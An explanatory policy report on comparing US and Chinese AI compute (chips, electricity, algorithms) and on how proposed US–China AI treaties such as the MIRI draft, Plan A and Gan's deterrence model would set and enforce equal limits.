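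Estimates of how far China's best models lag behind America's vary with the test. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's general index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

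In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

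Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by four months, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* described the performance gap as around 3 percent. A negotiator could not easily convert that percentage into months, let alone chips.

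### How the inputs combine

A chip without electricity is idle, and so is a power station with no chips to supply. A country's usable compute is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

C = min(H, E × r)

H is the combined capacity of its chips in H100-equivalents. E is the electricity available to run them, in megawatts, and r is the number of H100-equivalents that one megawatt can run. More efficient chips have a higher r.

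Algorithmic efficiency multiplies the result:

Effective compute = A × C

A is the country's algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline of 1. If its methods get twice as much capability from each operation, A is 2. The formulas leave out data, networking and the quality of the software that runs the chips, and they assume that a better method helps equally at every scale.

Suppose country A has chips equivalent to 1 million H100s and 1,000 megawatts to run them, so each megawatt runs 1,000 H100-equivalents. Country B has the same amount of electricity but chips equivalent to only 200,000 H100s. Its chips also need 2.5 times as much power for the same work, so each megawatt runs only 400 H100-equivalents.

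| Country B's position | Chip capacity | Electricity | Capacity the electricity could run | Usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200,000 | 1,000 MW | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice the electricity | 200,000 | 2,000 MW | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Five times the chips | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Five times the chips, 2.5 times the electricity | 1,000,000 | 2,500 MW | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

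At the start, B has twice the electricity its chips can use, so another 1,000 megawatts adds no usable compute. A treaty that counted B's electricity as compensation for A's chips would therefore leave B with a fifth of A's usable compute. Once B has five times as many chips, each extra megawatt adds 400 H100-equivalents until B reaches 2,500 megawatts, at which point it can match A despite its less efficient chips.

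The two governments could set an exchange rate between megawatts and chips, but it would hold only for the stocks they had that day. A megawatt is worth nothing to B at the start and 400 H100-equivalents later. It would be worth 1,000 to A if A had chips it lacked the power to run.

### Huawei's system and Nvidia's

In 2025 Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system. Patel and colleagues compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

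| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 times |
| Power | — | — | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of compute | — | — | 2.5 times |
| Total compute | — | — | Almost double |

Each Huawei chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei puts five times as many in each system as Nvidia puts in a rack. Judging by the power figures, one Huawei system does the work of about 1.64 Nvidia racks. To match 1,000 Nvidia racks, which hold 72,000 chips, China would need about 610 Huawei systems, which hold 234,000 chips and use 2.5 times the electricity.

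A country with spare electricity can supply the extra power. Patel and colleagues say China is short of chips rather than power, and think its abundant electricity makes a large, inefficient system a sensible design. Chinese developers have had mixed results training large models on domestic chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's.

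But Huawei has to produce the 234,000 chips first. McGuire calculated that even under very generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones. At 1.64 GB200 racks each, 5,000 Huawei systems would equal about 8,200 racks, less than 3 percent of Nvidia's total. Many of Nvidia's racks will also be more powerful than the GB200.

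The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Most of the others use slower memory or foreign memory from a stockpile that should run out this year. Until Chinese factories make more high-bandwidth memory, extra electricity will add little to China's total, as in the second row of the invented example.

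Estimates for working data centers show a similar difference in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI had about 1.7 million running on 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 900 per megawatt. The Huawei power figure covers only the computing equipment, while OpenAI's covers its data centers' total power, so the true difference is probably larger.

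The ratio of 2.5 will not last either. Nvidia says its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the generation that includes the GB200. If Huawei's efficiency stayed the same, China would need 13.5 times as much electricity to match a Rubin system's performance. Huawei will improve too, but a treaty signed in 2025 with a fixed rate of 2.5 would already need revision.

### Exchange rates inside the chip count

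H100-equivalents measure arithmetic performance, which matters most for training. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory.

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China with weak arithmetic and fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it also describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference. If a treaty counted chips by their value for inference, China's H20s would count as at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly seven times as many.

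Huawei's position also depends on the measure. In 2026 it will produce about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much arithmetic capacity. By 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1 percent as much arithmetic capacity as Nvidia and 3.2 percent as much memory bandwidth. Nuclear arms negotiators faced a similar choice over whether to count launchers, warheads or throw-weight. As in those talks, a single published ceiling would depend on technical decisions that few legislators would follow.

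### Why algorithms make a poor bargaining chip

Country B could also make up for its shortfall in chips with more efficient methods. If its methods were five times as efficient as A's, its 200,000 H100-equivalents would give it effective compute of 1 million, the same as A's.

That balance would hold only while A's methods did not improve. If A's efficiency rose threefold a year, A would reach B's present level in about 18 months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it would take about eight months, and Epoch AI's range of estimates implies anywhere from five to 28 months. B would be improving too, but to keep its fivefold lead it would have to invent new methods as fast as A invented or copied them. Jackson objected to relying on the American lead in warheads for the same reason.

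Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Knowing that something works encourages others to work on it. Epoch AI still doubts that copying is enough to close the gap between leading developers and the rest, so a lead in methods can have some lasting value.

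American developers often accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The Decoder also reports the argument that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more inventive. Moonshot built its own software to use chips efficiently because it had too few. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks strong research made up for much of Moonshot's shortage, but adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a good Chinese model's quality comes from better methods and how much from distillation or uncounted chips.

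This makes A almost impossible to estimate for a treaty. Negotiators could try to work backward from a model's performance, but they would need to know how much compute went into the model and agree on which test to use. In 2026 tests, Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on Moonshot's own set of benchmarks but far behind them in a simulated cyberattack.

A government also cannot trade algorithms the way it can withdraw weapons. In 1975 NATO proposed a trade of warheads for tanks, and if either side had broken that deal, the other could have sent its weapons back. A country that discloses a training method can still use it, so it has not reduced its own capability, and it cannot undo the disclosure if the deal collapses. It could instead promise to stop using the method, but its rival would have no good way to check.

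### How much compute an innovation takes

Chip limits might constrain algorithms indirectly, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied this possibility in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. All concerned pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Where the original papers gave enough information, he estimated the total operations in each innovation's experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

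Many of the 36 innovations needed very little computing power. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, used one machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be proven without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

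Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 10,000 eight-chip machines.

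The number of operations needed to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed a negligible number. The hardware capacity required roughly doubled each year. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress. But the cap would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025, so governments would have to accept far deeper cuts than a limit on the largest training runs would require.

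The study probably understates how much compute researchers used. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also covers only pretraining, although developers now get large gains from later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Barnett thinks a strong cap might even push them toward methods that need less compute.

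Equal chip ceilings in a bargain between the United States and China would therefore not keep their effective compute equal. Both countries could keep improving their algorithms under almost any ceiling they were likely to accept. Barnett suggests combining caps with other measures, such as laws, rather than giving up on managing algorithms.

### What an inspector could see

Outside observers can already learn a good deal about chips. Epoch AI followed construction at the Huawei site through satellite images. It inferred that buildings were in use because their cooling-tower fans were moving or, in one case, because cars were parked outside. Its estimate of computing capacity also relies on company statements and assumptions about which chips are inside, so an inspector with access to the building could produce a much more accurate one.

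Trade records can reveal chips that governments have not declared. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI found this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the records do not show where any such chips went.

Power stations are harder to hide than chips, but an inspector also needs to know what the electricity is for. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suggests that China could put large groups of chips in aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where their power use would look like normal industrial demand. A treaty that limited total electricity would also restrict the smelters.

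| | What an inspector could check | How long a lead might last |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and location, if the inspector can enter the site | Three to four years in chip performance, through at least 2030 |
| Electricity | Power stations and supply lines, but not always what the power is for | Probably many years |
| Algorithms | Very little | Months, or perhaps two years |

Epoch AI's estimate for chips assumes that export controls keep advanced manufacturing equipment out of China. Washington could shorten its lead by selling chips to China, as it decided to do with Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. The estimate for electricity is only a judgment based on how long China took to build its grid. Patel and colleagues call adding grid capacity "a lost muscle" in the United States, though high demand from AI companies gives the country a reason to regain that ability.

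Better algorithms could do more than any other Chinese asset to offset a shortage of chips today, but China's lead in them is likely to fade first. Its lead in electricity should last much longer but adds little until China has more chips. If Chinese factories solve their memory problem, the electricity could become very valuable, and an American government that had agreed to terms that treated it as worthless would regret them.

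### Chips as the new tonnage

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before a summit between Trump and Xi, argues against any formal limits. The institute, an American free-market think tank, sees "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". A model's parameter count gives little idea of its capability, and a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The institute recommends continued talks and crisis channels instead.

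Its argument against limits on algorithms is strong, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a good precedent. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built an enormous weapons program, which other governments could not distinguish from legitimate research. A ban on certain training methods would have the same weakness.

The naval example supports the institute's case less well. The institute points out that Japan left the Washington treaty system after the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around its limits. But Japan left openly, with two years' notice. The other powers' problem was Japan's policy, and a better unit of measurement than the ton would not have solved it.

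Chips are also more like tonnage than parameters are. They are physical objects, a few companies design most of them, and they need buildings with large power supplies. Tonnage was an imperfect measure, since ships of the same weight could differ in guns, armor and speed, but the naval powers used it because they could agree on how to calculate it. McGuire considers total computing power the best single measure of a country's ability to produce AI hardware. A limit on chips could therefore work as a limit on hardware, provided nobody presented it as proof that the two countries' AI was equal.

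The count would have a wide margin of error at first. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPU chips account for between 3.1 million and 4.5 million of these. The difference of 1.4 million is about two-thirds of China's estimated total at the end of 2025. Google knows how many chips it has, so a treaty requiring companies to declare their stocks could remove much of this uncertainty on the American side. An accurate declaration of smuggled chips would be harder to get from China.

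### National totals and concentrated capacity

Harithas agrees that compute should be the main unit for comparing the United States and China, but thinks national totals don't measure what matters. In the CSIS paper, he projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled ones. He argued that China could still match the leading American developers if it gathered enough of its chips in one place. He also warned against "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what is important.

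Suppose country A divides its 1 million H100-equivalents equally among five developers, while country B gives all 200,000 of its H100-equivalents to one. The national totals differ by five to one, but each developer has the same amount. A treaty that gave B a compensating advantage for its smaller total might put B's developer ahead of any of A's five.

Later figures give this argument some support. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a national total is a poor guide to what any one of them can do. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used roughly half for research and training. China had an estimated 2 million in total, more than twice the amount OpenAI used for those purposes. If Beijing had pooled every chip in the country for one developer, that developer could have had more compute for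 research than OpenAI.

In practice, that would have meant taking chips from companies that were using them to serve customers, and moving or connecting many types of machines. China does not seem close to doing this. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American data center that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Harithas himself expected concentration to stop working in the long run, because training a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030.

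How concentrated each country's chips were would still matter to the terms of a treaty. An equal national ceiling would let each country choose how to divide its chips, much as SALT II let each side choose its mix of missiles and bombers. If negotiators were worried about the most powerful single project, they would need a second limit on how much compute one developer or site could use. Inspectors would then have to identify who was using the chips as well as count them, and users are harder to identify by satellite.

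## Equal limits in proposed AI treaties

The most detailed proposals for an AI agreement between the United States and China would not give the two countries equal numbers of chips. A draft treaty from 2025 sets the same limit on the size of a training run everywhere. A plan from 2026 has both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability together, while the United States keeps more chips. A mathematical model published in November 2026 suggests that the closer the two countries are in number of chips, the harder a pause would be to enforce, because each side would have less time to respond if the other cheated.

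### One training limit for every country

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop governments and companies from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely, which could take decades. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks such an AI could cause human extinction. The agreement's main rule sets two thresholds for the total operations used in a training run.

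| Size of a new training run | Rule for every country |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

This applies numerical equality to an activity instead of a stock of weapons. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, 1,000 of them would reach the upper threshold in 29 days. Both countries have far more than 1,000, so under the treaty America could not use its extra chips for a larger training run than China's. It could still use them to run existing models for more users.

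Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They set the thresholds low because they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. Two models near the 2025 frontier, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. Negotiators could choose different thresholds, and the parties could change them later.

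The draft also requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach the upper threshold. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the downsides of their proposal, but accept it because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so they want nearly every country to join.

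The thresholds satisfy the wording of the Jackson Amendment, because they hold the United States to no lower level than China. But Jackson paired equal levels with a vigorous weapons research program so that the United States could keep its technical lead. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. The country that is ahead would lose more under the draft, much as equal tank ceilings in 1990 required larger cuts from the Warsaw Pact.

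The draft treats countries less equally in running the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council with power over the terms. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its scenario, known as Plan A, is meant to slow AI development without stopping it. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and expects that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without such a plan.

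The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate nearly all existing ones. They then move the chips into data centers that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models there, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at the level of the best human experts, and they resume raising it in 2040. During the pause, researchers work on making more powerful systems safe, with help from AIs at that level.

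So the plan sets equal limits on the capability each country may develop and how fast it may advance. It also largely equalizes methods, because companies must publish their research. The Consortium, the international body that runs the agreement, then decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

The Plan A scenario does not equalize countries' chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, gives the national shares.

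| Share of world AI compute | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

The American lead over China in compute would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. The United States would not have to give up chips, because the world's total compute would grow, by Davidson's estimate, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. American compute would therefore grow more than 4,000-fold and Chinese compute about 25,000-fold.

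Under the plan, countries keep some chips in "cold storage", divided in the same proportions as before the deal. This reserve matters because the plan enforces its terms through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either side breaks the deal, the other can destroy the violator's data centers and stop sending the messages.

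Each country can therefore destroy the other's working data centers, but if both did, the United States would have about ten times as much compute as China instead of less than twice as much. Davidson points out that this gives China a reason not to carry out its threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centers, it would lose its own too and fall further behind.

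### Who benefits from a tie

Alexander writes that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This helps explain why Beijing might agree, but it also gives American legislators an obvious reason to refuse. As under the 1974 Vladivostok accord, the side that is behind would gain the right to build up, but China would have a stronger reason to use that right than the United States had then. China would also have access to published American methods.

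Forethought develops the American objection. If the deal collapsed and a race began, China would have nearly caught up in compute and would know the leading algorithms. Its industrial strength might then let it overtake the United States. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centers, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips but keep what it had learned. Davidson does not think this objection defeats the plan, because he expects the plan to reduce the danger of AI taking control by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like versions that better preserve the present balance.

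China might not see a tie in AI as a gain. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. It argues that an American lead of perhaps eight months in AI would be unlikely to convince a confident rising power that it faced ruin. Chinese leaders would have to believe they faced ruin to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

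Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, or failed to see how dangerous a short delay could be, the argument for Chinese participation would be much weaker. But he said this would make an American government more eager for a deal, because "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". He is probably right, but this does not show that both governments would want a deal at the same time. The country in the lead needs another motive, which in Plan A is fear of losing control of AI. A president who did not share that fear would mainly see the shift in chip shares from 80 against 8 to 35 against 20.

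*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) begins its list of common criticisms with the claims that America would never accept the plan and that China would never accept it. Zvi takes the symmetry of many of the criticisms as a sign that the scenario is doing something right. Opposite complaints can indicate a balanced bargain, but here both could be correct. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the plan's own estimates put its chance of happening between 3 and 15 percent. They also put the chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

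### Who decides where the ceiling is

Both governments know what they may have under a limit of 2,400 launchers, but not under a capability ceiling, because somebody has to judge whether a new method or model would exceed it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has no procedure for making that judgment. It quotes the scenario's account of a 2031 dispute over continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills while in use. A Chinese company makes progress on it, and Chinese regulators consider it safe. American regulators want to ban it because they test models before release and could not know what a model might learn afterward. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and shouting Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, with their opinions "weighted by bargaining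 clout".

According to the critique, agreements are supposed to leave less room for this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results than power alone would. Under Plan A, two governments that failed to agree would have little recourse except threatening to destroy each other's data centers. In the critique's view, a system for settling disputes would also be hard to add, because two members have no tiebreaker and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

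Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and thought it had chosen well. He invited critics to suggest a better system and said the team would adopt one that worked. He argued that even without a better system, open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present race.

That answers the charge that the plan would be worse than nothing, but the critic's main concern was whether governments would sign it. Each would give its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy. That power would also be unequal if one economy depended more on AI. If China relied less on chips, it might gain from a mutual shutdown even when nobody had broken the rules. Nuclear deterrence also has clearer warning signs. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival had started a dangerous AI project.

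The MIRI draft is easier to apply in this respect, because a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the rule in either country, regardless of the two presidents' opinions. The draft's restrictions on research would still need the kind of judgment that Plan A requires, because somebody would have to decide which work leads toward superintelligence.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training rule | Same thresholds everywhere | Same capability ceiling |
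| Chips held | No equal share required | Gap narrowed, not closed |
| Pace | Stopped for everyone | Raised together, then paused |
| Judgment needed | Mainly about research | About methods and capability |

### How much time a lead provides

An agreement to pause lasts only if each side can detect the other's cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to estimate how much time that is. It models a leader and a follower that have both agreed to stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

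The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap at the start is G, the months needed to catch a leader that has stopped are

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose a follower trails the leader by 100 points. Its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But diffusion adds only about 6.7 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and 1.3 when it is 10. The follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows.

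Gan's baseline gives the same result. A follower six months behind takes 12.0 months to catch a paused leader, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

| Follower six months behind | Time to catch up at the start | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of early progress from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
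| None from diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | Never |
| None from diffusion, equal compute | 4.4 months | Never |

The last column depends on what monitoring costs. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the country isn't caught in time, but a country caught in time ends up in the open race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as cooperating. If the chance is higher, cooperating is the better choice.

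Inspectors have a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation within a 12-month window if detection takes 31 months on average. For the same chance within 4.4 months, detection would have to take about 12 months on average, which requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to the 1.5 units it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the monitoring needed exceeds that limit when the window is shorter than 6.89 months.

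This is a modest standard of deterrence. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A country that thought a single breach would be fatal would want far more monitoring.

### What drives the estimates

The 12.0-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project and calculated that, for the two to be consistent, 81 percent of the follower's early progress would have to come from the leader through diffusion. The follower would then do very little research of its own, about as much as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute.

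The 4.4-month case both gives the follower the leader's compute and removes diffusion. Equal compute shortens the window because the follower's own research does not fade as the gap closes. The model also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. If extra compute helped more than that, chip ratios would matter more.

China has more than 1.7 percent of America's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the world total and China has 10 percent, which puts China at about 14 percent of the American level. Gan's formula for a follower that relies only on its own research can be applied to the chip ratios in the proposals.

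| US-China compute ratio | Time to close a six-month gap without diffusion |
|---|---|
| 10 to 1 (Plan A, before the deal) | 11.3 months |
| 7.2 to 1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 10.0 months |
| 1.75 to 1 (Plan A in 2040) | 5.7 months |
| 1 to 1 | 4.4 months |

These figures are based on the assumption that both countries devote the same share of their compute to research. They suggest that the change in chip shares under Plan A would halve the time available to respond and so double the monitoring needed. That time could be even shorter because Plan A's open research would probably narrow the six-month gap.

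Growth in compute has a similar effect. Gan assumes that both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause. Their AI does not advance, but a secret project that starts later has more chips to use. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the baseline, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, although Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. If compute doubled every three months, this would happen after month 10.9.

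Without growth in compute, the window in this model would not shrink, which is an argument for limiting chips as well as capability. Davidson has a different reason for limiting chips. He compares the growing stock of chips under Plan A to dry tinder, because a country that broke the agreement in 2040 could improve its AI about 600 times as fast as it could have without the extra compute. He leans toward freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, written by the team behind the plan, also says that a version based mainly on limiting compute could be easier to enforce. Davidson acknowledges that limiting compute has a drawback, since developers with plenty of it can use designs whose reasoning is easier for people to read.

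Equal capability causes a different problem. If the two countries' AIs are equally good, a cheater takes the lead on the first day, so the window as Gan defines it is zero. An agreement can then work only if a short lead is not decisive. At Gan's monitoring cost, cooperation is never worthwhile if a six-month lead is enough to win, but it is worthwhile until month 12.4 if winning takes a 12-month lead.

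The model's results therefore conflict with the political case for equal figures. The dates also depend on what each country expects from an open race. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, so cooperation would end after month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader expected only 45 percent, cooperation would last until month 25.7, because the follower, whose cheating is harder to respond to in time, would have more to lose. Equal shares work best only when both countries have equally long windows.

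A lead also protects only the country that has it, because the leader can respond while the follower catches up. The lead gives the follower no such time if the leader cheats, and Gan simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. When he lets that period shrink as compute grows, cooperation can end after month 12.4. Beijing would therefore have little reason to find an American lead reassuring.

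Other assumptions affect the dates more than the direction of the results. Gan says he had no evidence to guide some of the values he assigns to the two countries. He also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in his baseline a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the final milestone first. If an open race is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project's example suggests, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not believable at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. With the risks in that example, cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

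### Building the limits into chips

Lower monitoring costs would make up for a shorter window. Halving them in Gan's baseline keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8 and would make an agreement possible even with a follower that had equal compute.

One way to reduce the cost is to have the hardware enforce the rules. In 2025 Onni Aarne and James Petrie proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", secure devices attached to AI chips that could check what the chips were doing and block forbidden uses. They discussed using the devices to maintain a balance of power between states, as well as to enforce safety rules. The devices could let each government prove that it was complying, or they could enforce international rules directly, which authorized bodies would update with cryptographic signatures.

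Such devices could enforce almost any ratio the two governments chose. For example, they could hold both countries to the same amount of training, or let one do twice as much as the other. But the governments would still have to agree on the numbers and justify them at home.

The devices would also have to withstand attack by a government that owned the chips. Plan A's encrypted messages are a simple version of the same idea, and Davidson warns that a cheater might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism first. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant devices, partly because they would allow more safe uses of chips with fewer inspections. Until such devices exist, the group's draft relies on on-site inspectors. If the system accepts updates, whoever controls the signatures controls the limits, which brings back the question Plan A left open.

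### Whether counting and capping misreads AI

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that works mainly on nuclear strategy, argues that counting and capping rests on a misunderstanding of AI. If it is right, these proposals have a more basic problem than which number to make equal.

The strongest evidence for the charge is how quickly better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now will produce as much capability as one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. At tenfold a year, it will match one of 10^27. Two countries that obeyed the same cap throughout would both have far more capable AI than it was meant to allow. Limits on missile launchers similarly left room for more warheads per missile, but a missile can carry only so many. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much capability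 better algorithms can get from a given amount of compute.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their threshold will become more capable, potentially much more so. They therefore propose restricting research as well as capping compute, and letting the parties lower the threshold. One of them, Peter Barnett, had found in his own study that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. On this view, the cap has to prevent the largest training runs and give inspectors something they can check, but it does not have to measure how capable the models are.

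The best reply to the institute is that chips can be counted, which holds even if they are a poor measure of capability. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and a government that did not count them would have to rely on promises about software that it could hardly check. SALT's negotiators likewise counted launchers because launchers were easier to verify.

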